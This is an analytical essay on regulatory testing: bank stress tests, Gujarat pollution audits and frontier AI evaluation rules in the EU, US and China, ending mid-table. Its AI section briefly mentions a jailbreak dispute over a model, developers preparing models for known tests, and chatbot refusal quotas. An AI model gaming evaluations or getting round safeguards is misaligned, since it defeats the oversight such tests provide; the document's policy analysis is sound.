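American regulators had already tried to base capital requirements on a stress test of their own. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 their holdings and guarantees covered $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt. A 1992 law created an agency to supervise them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and ordered it to design the test, which took almost a decade. When the test took effect in 2002, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company able to meet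 it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government declared both insolvent and took control of them. The rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at two of the Fed's regional banks, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three quarters of the companies' business. They could do this because OFHEO had published its equations. They gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error came from the model and not from a wrong economic forecast. The errors were small until 2006. The share of loans defaulting over two years was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, but the model predicted about 0.5% in both years.

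OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data, the errors after 2006 fell by about half.

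Adding credit scores, local unemployment and whether the borrower had documented their income improved the model further. OFHEO could not have included credit scores at the start, because lenders had barely begun to use them, but it could have added them later. According to Frame and colleagues, a model with these additions and regular updates would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the rescue. They used a commercial sample of the companies' loans because the companies' own records were not available, but the sample closely matched the totals they could check.

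The house price scenario was also too mild. The law required OFHEO to find the worst regional mortgage losses on record, and it chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that house prices would move as they had in that region, where they fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the crisis they fell by 18% nationally. Frame and colleagues do not blame the test for this by itself, because the economic cost of a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might exceed the benefits. That is a fair defence of the 11%, but the scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become most likely to default. With the actual price path and the better model, the shortage would have been visible at the end of 2006.

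OFHEO also assumed that the companies would do no new business, so each test covered only the mortgages they already had. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 did most of the damage. OFHEO had decided in the 1990s that guessing how many mortgages the companies would buy, and of what quality, was not worth the trouble.

### Why nobody updated it

The law required OFHEO to disclose the model fully, so OFHEO published the scenarios, equations and estimated values in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as part of the regulation. Frame and colleagues suggest that the model stayed the same partly because this made any material change cumbersome. OFHEO had issued its first proposal in 1996 and its final rule in 2001, and a revision could have meant repeating much of that process. An earlier version of their study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame,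 Gerardi and Willen, 2013), gives this explanation more weight.

They offer this as a possible explanation and cannot prove it. It also treats publishing a model and making it hard to change as one thing, though a regulator could do the first without the second. It could revise its estimates every year and publish the new ones on the same day. OFHEO's estimates were hard to change because they had become law.

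The study does not show that the companies gamed the test either. They bought more mortgages from borrowers with little documentation, a risk the model left out, but Freddie Mac had little reason to tune its portfolio to the test. From 2003 to 2007 the test required it to hold capital of less than 2% of its assets, while a cruder flat minimum required between 3% and 4.5%, which was still not enough.

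### The argument over secrecy

The Fed avoided OFHEO's problem by keeping much of its model confidential. It published general descriptions, and later more detail, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result. The Fed could therefore update the model every year without asking for approval.

Banks say this makes the test arbitrary. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that results are volatile and that different modelling assumptions could change them significantly, so the public should be able to see which ones the Fed has chosen. A bank whose requirement rises by $7 billion cannot tell whether its loans have become riskier or the Fed has changed an equation, and it has no way to point out a mistake. American agencies normally have to publish binding rules in draft and invite comments, and a model that sets a bank's legal requirement is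 hard to distinguish from a binding rule. This seems to be the banks' best argument. Their point about modelling assumptions is weaker, because publishing one of several plausible models does not make it the right one.

Critics of disclosure expect banks to adjust their portfolios to suit a test they know. Suppose a published model projects losses of 6% on mortgages above 80% of a house's value and 3% on the rest. A bank with $20 billion of loans at 81% could get its borrowers to pay off another 1% of the house's value, and its projected losses would drop from $1.2 billion to about $600 million, although the loans would be hardly any safer. OFHEO's model had a dividing line at 80%. During the housing boom, some people took a first mortgage of exactly 80% and a second loan that did not appear in the data, mostly to avoid paying for mortgage insurance. When Frame and colleagues added a marker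 for the 80% loans to their model, the forecasts barely changed, so this weakness probably did little harm.

The other fear is that banks will all converge on one model. Ben Bernanke, who then led the Fed, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture". The Fed's estimate overrides a bank's own when the two differ, so banks have an incentive to copy the Fed's model. A risk missing from that model would then be missing from theirs too, which is the danger the Basel Committee saw in a single official model. Governments that keep their tests of AI models secret can defend the secrecy on similar grounds.

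### How predictable a secret test can be

Secrecy works only if it leaves some uncertainty about the result, and Glasserman and Tangirala found little uncertainty in the tests of 2012 to 2014. For the 18 banks that took part throughout, the projected losses on each kind of loan in 2013 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that one year's projections predict the next year's perfectly.

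Part of this is due to bank size, because JPMorgan will lose more dollars than a regional bank. When the two researchers measured losses as a share of loans, the correlation across all categories was 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs. For individual categories, it ranged from 0.41 for second mortgages to 0.99 for miscellaneous consumer loans. So the results were predictable, but less so than the headline figure implies.

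In 2014 the Fed published results for two scenarios, "adverse" and "severely adverse", each made up of 252 numbers. Nearly every bank's losses rose in proportion from the first scenario to the second. For Bank of America, losses on all seven kinds of loan were a little over 25% higher. If the two recessions had differed in kind, and not only in severity, one should have hurt mortgage lenders more and the other, say, credit card lenders. Glasserman and Tangirala suspect that the testing process produced the proportional losses and that real losses would be less orderly.

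Investors seem to have learned little from the 2014 results. On the day after the announcement, a bank's projected losses had no significant relationship to its share price. The Fed announced its decision on Citigroup at the same time, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. In 2009, however, investors had learned a lot from the results about the banks that needed capital.

A predictable test can be a good one, since a bank whose loans barely change should get much the same result each year. Glasserman and Tangirala worry, however, that banks will adapt to one fixed hurdle and build up risks elsewhere that are harder to detect. They also doubt that a routine test will survive pressure to weaken it, given its cost. They propose using more scenarios, making the scenarios differ in kind, and modeling how one bank's trouble spreads to others. These changes would make results somewhat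 less predictable even if every equation were public. But publishing the equations would still help a bank see which loans to swap, which it can't learn from last year's losses.

Despite this, the buffer can be volatile, as the banks complain, because it depends on income minus losses relative to the bank's size, and small changes in either income or losses can move the difference a lot. Projected pre-tax income as a share of assets had a correlation of only 0.72 between 2013 and 2014, although one bank, Ally, accounted for much of the instability.

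The test has also changed who lends to whom. In a 2020 study of small business lending, the economists Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk and colleagues found that the banks whose capital requirements rose most because of the tests moved credit from riskier places to safer ones and charged more for small loans. They found no fall in total credit, apparently because smaller banks not subject to the test lent more. The test seems to be working as intended, since banks should take less risk when their capital requirements reflect it. But if the Fed's model overstates the risk of a type of loan, every large bank has the same reason to avoid it.

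### Banks win the right to comment

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the test. The same month, trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed, demanding more transparency and a part in writing the rules. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

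In October 2025, under Bowman, the Fed published its models for comment, with their equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. The proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), also covered the scenarios. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test stayed close to the previous year's method because the comment period ran until 21 February 2026, too late for that year's test.

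The Fed also announced on 4 February 2026 that it would leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test therefore did not change banks' capital requirements. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined projected fall in capital was the smallest since the Fed reformed the system in 2020.

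Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he said he had opposed putting the models through public comment because it would make the tests "stagnate", and that they were already stagnating. OFHEO's history supports his concern about stagnation. The freeze probably did little harm, though, because an update would have lowered requirements or left them unchanged.

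The Federal Reserve Board adopted the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, gives the fullest account. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the worse result will count, which is a small step towards the variety that Glasserman and Tangirala wanted. From 2028 the Fed will set each bank's buffer from the average of its last two test results. It expects this to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

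The half follows from simple arithmetic. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its averaged result changes between the second and third year by

(x₃ + x₂) ÷ 2 − (x₂ + x₁) ÷ 2 = (x₃ − x₁) ÷ 2.

When results vary at random around a steady level, two tests differ by about as much whether they are one year apart or two, so averaging two years of results cuts the yearly change in the requirement by about half. When risk is rising, averaging delays the response. If the projected fall for the $1 trillion bank goes from 3 points to 5, the Fed will count only 4 in the first year, and the bank will have $10 billion less capital than its latest test alone would require.

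The Levy Economics Institute accepts that averaging makes requirements slightly stricter while projected capital declines are shrinking, as they have been since 2024, but it mainly criticizes the test itself. The declines have shrunk because the Fed projects higher income, helped by high interest rates, not because it projects lower losses. High rates also reduce the market value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans banks already own, and much of that loss stays out of the capital figures until a bank has to sell. The Fed's scenario assumes that rates fall in a recession, so it doesn't test one in which they stay high. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet taken part in the Fed's test, but a scenario with falling rates probably would not have revealed the problem.

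Public comment could help here, since anyone can now tell the Fed that its scenarios leave something out, but banks have the most staff to study the equations and the most to gain from changing them. According to a Federal Reserve memo, the final 2026 scenarios had smaller shocks to some securities and commodities than the draft. That change may have been a sensible correction and is far too little to show regulatory capture, but each year's comment period will give banks another chance to argue for a milder test.

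### Making the test matter less

American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr would instead make the results non-binding, so the test would no longer set capital, and raise the minimum requirement for all banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital and to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Feldberg and Metrick, in *Stress Tests and Policy*, make a related case for calm periods, when they think supervisors should use severe scenarios to learn about new risks and be wary of forcing sudden changes in one bank's capital.

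If the test carried no penalty, banks would gain little from tuning their portfolios to it, and the Fed could change the scenario every year without a lawsuit. But banks might then take the test less seriously. Higher minimum capital requirements would have to replace the current buffer, and a flat minimum could bring back the gaming seen under Basel I. This approach would also need a majority on a board that voted six to one the other way in September.

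## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who picks and pays the tester

The Federal Reserve can run its own test because it has only 32 banks to examine. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of a state in western India, oversees about 20,000 factories. It sends inspectors, but it also relies on private auditors for many of the dirtier factories. When four economists began working with the Board in 2009, the factories chose and paid these auditors themselves, much as European carmakers paid the laboratories that ran their exhaust tests.

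*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the Gujarat Pollution Control Board stopped half of a group of factories from choosing their own auditors. The legal limits and measuring methods stayed the same for every factory, so the experiment shows the effect of the tester's incentives. The histories of cars, medicines and banks can't show this as clearly, because several things usually changed at once.

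### An audit cheaper than its own measurements

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards. Auditors visit a factory three times a year for about a day each, measure what comes out of its chimney and waste pipe, and report to the factory and the Board. On paper, the system had good safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

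Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping many of the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and the Board hardly used them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the Board did not follow up on them, but lost.

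### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, the economists assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which on average covered the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges then re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

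Re-testing one reading in five may not sound like much. But suppose an audit firm has five factories, visits each three times a year and invents every reading. If each visit has a 20% chance of a re-test, the chance that none of the 15 gets one is

0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035.

The accuracy formula, however, averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor could make up for understating one pollutant by overstating another.

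### Readings just under the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers re-tested a sample of factories in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not know that re-tests were possible. The results were most striking for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories were within the limit and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

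A cluster of readings just below a limit can occur without cheating. Factories might aim for that level because cleaning up further costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit where the industry could just meet it, which would be a form of regulatory capture. But in either case the engineers would have found the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, probably because inventing a passing figure is cheaper than measuring a good one.

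Factories knew when the auditors were coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have run their filters only on audit days. This could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why so many readings fell in one narrow band. Auditors in the reformed system also announced their visits, yet their reports were much closer to the re-tests.

The table compares the auditors' reports with the re-tests at the end of the second year. The figures for all eight pollutants combine the study's estimates.

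| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate matter just below the limit, according to re-tests | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to re-tests | 56% | 62% |

In the ordinary system, about 29% of readings falsely passed. The reform cut that to about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. The Board saw about a third as many violations in ordinary reports as there really were, and 86% as many in reformed reports.

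The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the change in reporting did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. In 2010, 15 firms worked under both systems at the same time. Over the two years, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked in the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the re-test result from each firm's reading, points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

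### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the economists had pollution measured at all the factories they could reach, including those that had never submitted a report. Factories in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution could fall without bringing many more readings within the limit because the worst factories were so far over it. One common measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories that did not send their water on for further treatment, against a limit of 30. If a factory at that average cut its reading by 0.3 standard deviations, the average effect for water pollutants, the reading would fall by about a third to 130,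 still more than four times the limit.

The Board's penalties explain why the dirtiest factories were the ones that cut pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from accurate reports, so accurate reporting alone did not make them clean up.

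The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue, fairly convincingly, that the extreme readings are real, because those factories had a record of violations. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. For the same reason, their estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits is very rough, as they acknowledge.

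The reform also did not reach factories that ignored the audit requirement. In both groups, between a quarter and just over a third of factories submitted no report in a given year, and the economists suspect that the dirtiest were among them.

### Which part did the work

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win customers, whoever paid the fee. Randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements without a decent fee. Without re-tests, auditors could easily pocket a higher fee or pay it back to the factory.

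The study's cost figures support the last point. On average, auditors earned 21,000 rupees more per audit in the reformed system, while visiting the factory and analysing the samples cost about 26,000. Many auditors would have made more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the results. Even the gap of 17,500 rupees between the best and the worst pay would not have covered the cost of measuring. If auditors considered money, they must also have considered the future work they could lose if the Board caught them.

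The accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell gradually. When the accuracy pay began in 2010, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, while reported pollution in the ordinary group stayed flat. Factories are unlikely to have become dirtier overnight, so the auditors probably became more truthful. But the economists also reallocated the auditors that January, and 27 audit firms took part instead of 18, so the jump may be partly due to the new pairings.

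The evidence on re-tests is even weaker. In the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately at a factory if another factory they audited had recently been re-tested, perhaps because they realised that their other reports might be checked too.

India's national government has since adopted random assignment, the first part of the package. Under rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), auditors must pass an examination or show enough experience, and "a random assignment method" matches them to projects. But the rules also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and although a supervising agency must monitor the auditors, its listed duties do not include re-testing a sample of their readings. Law and Other Things' *The Environment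 Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. On the evidence from Gujarat, the missing fee rules and re-tests look like the bigger risk, because auditors who cannot afford to take measurements and expect no checks have a strong reason to invent readings.

### Visits by rule and visits by choice

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment by the same economists in Gujarat, on the Board's own inspectors. It covered 960 factories, including the 473 in the audit study. The Board doubled the rate of inspections for a random half of the factories, but the extra visits were assigned among them by lottery. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a factory was in.

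Doubling inspections had little effect. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that the share of readings within the limit rose by about 4 percentage points from 61%, an increase that was only weakly significant. The number of factories at more than twice the limit hardly changed. A letter reminding factories of their legal duties had no measurable effect.

Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits than on the ones they chose themselves. When the Board used its own judgement, half of the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

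The economists estimated that figure by fitting a model of how factories respond to the threat of punishment to the experiment's data. They did not run a trial directly comparing the two kinds of visit. The extra inspections were also added to the normal ones, so inspectors had already visited many of the worst factories.

The inspectors did seem to know something about which factories polluted most, though. The economists measured pollution at the end of the experiment and did not tell the Board the results. Over the following year, control-group factories measured at more than five times the limit got about 0.7 more visits than factories within it, where the average was 1.4. This held even after the economists allowed for the Board's own recent readings, so inspectors must have been using other signs, perhaps complaints or what they could see and smell from the road.

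Their information was still poor, and the economists conclude that better monitoring would reduce pollution. In their simulations, a regulator that can detect few of the differences between factories does best by concentrating on the few that look worst. With better information, it should spread its visits more widely to catch moderately dirty factories that could clean up cheaply.

Random assignment helped in the audit experiment because it stopped factories, which wanted lenient auditors, from choosing their own. It did not help in the inspection experiment because the regulator already had a rough idea of where the problems were, and random assignment kept it from choosing which factories to inspect. This is an argument for letting assessors choose their own confirmatory tests, as the UN rules for driverless cars allow, and against the American carmakers' wish for tests with clear boundaries.

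The argument for letting inspectors choose which factories to visit assumes that they are honest. They could take bribes to stay away from a factory, and a regulator under the industry's influence would misuse the same freedom. Gujarat's inspectors did visit dirty factories more often, but this isn't evidence that inspectors elsewhere would. A regulator could protect itself by keeping a small share of visits random. Those visits would catch fewer offenders than the chosen ones, but they would show the regulator what its inspectors were missing.

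### Few testers and secret technology

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Random assignment is much less effective where only a few firms can do the work. If three firms share an industry equally, a company has a one in three chance of getting the same tester next year, and it knows it will meet all of them again soon. A ban is also a weaker threat, because the regulator would lose a third of its testers by banning one firm.

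Duflo and colleagues point out that a small market also has an advantage, since a well-known firm has more to lose from a false report. But they add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

The Gujarat audits were also easy to hand over, because a new auditor could arrive with the standard equipment and measure waste water on the first day. Learning a bank's books takes much longer, as does learning an AI model, which several proposals would have independent auditors do. The economists suggest that where auditors must do a lot of work to understand a client, a regulator could assign them for several years at a time. That would save effort, but it would give the auditor and the company time to become friendly.

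The important change was that factories no longer chose their testers. Random assignment made the experiment's results reliable, and it stops anyone from bribing the official who makes the match, but it is probably unnecessary. In an industry with three possible testers, the regulator could appoint one.

Companies' need for secrecy makes this harder. A company might accept a tester it chose and bound by contract, but object to one that will work for its main rival next year. India's new rules require auditors to keep everything they learn about a project confidential and treat a breach as misconduct. They also bar anyone who has ever had a financial interest in the project. In a young industry, rules that strict could exclude most people who understand the technology, because they have worked for the companies that make it.

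Central payment avoids most of these difficulties because the source of the tester's fee does not affect a company's secrets. Re-testing is harder because a second outsider has to see the product, although the regulator's own staff could do it. It also needs a method that two teams can repeat. In Gujarat, the engineers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their results pointed to a false report. If each tester designs its own tests, two honest teams may get very different results, and a regulator could not tell from the gap alone which of them to punish.

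## Frontier AI laws: who decides what is tested

Re-testing worked in Gujarat because the auditors and the engineers measured soot and waste water the same way. Governments have no agreed method for testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Most of the new laws on frontier AI therefore leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. China and the US federal government are partial exceptions. China sets pass marks for chatbots, and the US government has ordered a secret test of AI models' hacking ability.

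### Europe: a code until there is a standard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Once European standards bodies write a standard, following it will count as evidence of compliance. Until then, providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance.

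The European Commission published that code in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider chooses the tests, which must meet general criteria for scientific rigour, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

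The Commission's AI Office receives the provider's reasoning in a report on each model, but it doesn't approve models before release. It can demand more information and run confirmatory tests, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 55, but must find its own way to show compliance.

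### Three states and the developer's own rulebook

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays some duties by a year. The three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

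These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also follow it, as DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes. This is management-based regulation, but stricter than the Massachusetts law, which did not require users of toxic chemicals to follow their own plans. The companies also report their risk assessments and serious incidents to the state. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), companies in Illinois must publish a summary of their assessments by the time they release a new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

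The developer chooses both the test method and the pass mark. Under SB 53, the framework must describe the company's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous abilities, but the law does not set those thresholds.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits to ten named tests before every release, and another commits to testing "as appropriate". If both skip nine of the ten tests, the first has clearly broken its framework and the second probably has not. Publishing the frameworks gives companies some reason to be specific, since journalists and customers can complain about vague ones, but company lawyers will usually prefer vague wording. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for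 later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Illinois goes further than the other two states and requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. So an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised even if the tests were poor.

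Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws reach practically every major developer in the world because they cover any company whose models people in these states can use. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency oversee compliance. An emergency agency can receive incident reports, but it would need very different staff to judge the quality of a test for biological weapons risks.

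### Washington: a voluntary test nobody can read

The US federal government has no law on testing frontier models and started with agreements instead. By May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

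In May, the White House cancelled a ceremony for President Trump to sign an order on reviewing AI models, about three hours before it was due to start. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

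The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The benchmark is used to identify models that deserve a closer look, but the order doesn't specify what result would justify delaying a release. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

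Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department stopped a release anyway. It issued an export-control directive banning foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Officials were worried about Mythos's hacking abilities. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. The public lost access to both models for nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

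Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI got permission for a broad release on 8 July.

In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, then declined to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The known details come from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review, the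 developer has to limit its own employees' access and log who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which makes sense because further training can change what a model does.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a closed model from sale, so only a test before release could prevent harm.

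Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the government refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit.

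Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the hacking tasks could prepare its model for them, as carmakers prepared for the exhaust cycle, and the tasks might also help attackers. But setting a deadline or allowing appeals would not help anyone cheat. De Mooy points to encryption export rules, which published the key lengths that triggered a review while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the AI framework to include public criteria for covered models, a time limit for reviews and a way for developers to challenge the result. If the time ran out, the model would be released. She also asks how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access, since it has published no criteria.

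De Mooy doesn't think a published number would be enough by itself. With the EU threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, or the 10²⁶ in some American bills, a developer knows before training whether the rules will apply. But a company can stay just below the line, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, and a little extra training can add new abilities afterwards. A test of what the model can do avoids these problems, but leaves developers unsure whether the rules apply until they have a model to test. The order does let them ask the government while a model is still in development.

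### China: numbers for everything

China's rules are closer to a regulator-specified test. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended, but it supports the registration of services that can influence public opinion, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

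The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern discrimination or political content, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. The rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Providers write their own test questions, but the standard sets how many they need and how they should score the answers.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
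|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is needed because a chatbot that refused to answer anything would pass the first two. The provider must ask the chatbot ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history, customs and politics. The provider must also update the questions at least once a month, which makes the test harder to prepare for than a cycle that stays the same for decades.

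The provider still has plenty of freedom, because it writes the questions. It needs at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14, which makes

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130.

That leaves 870 questions of the 2,000 for it to spread as it likes. If the model gives unsafe answers to 15% of the required questions and the other 870 are too easy to fail, its overall failure rate is

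0.15 × 1,130 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 8.5%,

and it will almost certainly pass. Averaging across risks also hides concentrated failures. A model that failed every question on three of the 17 risks would lose only 7.5 points. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, although with as few as 20 questions per risk the results would be noisy.

A more basic limit is that these tests cover only what a chatbot tells the public, so a model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks could pass them all. China can set numerical requirements for these tests partly because a censor or a lawyer can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable. The English translation's editors also question how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

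As of December 2026 the four decisions fall to different people in each system.

| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Provider, within the code's criteria | Developer | Government, in secret | Provider writes questions; standard sets number and coverage |
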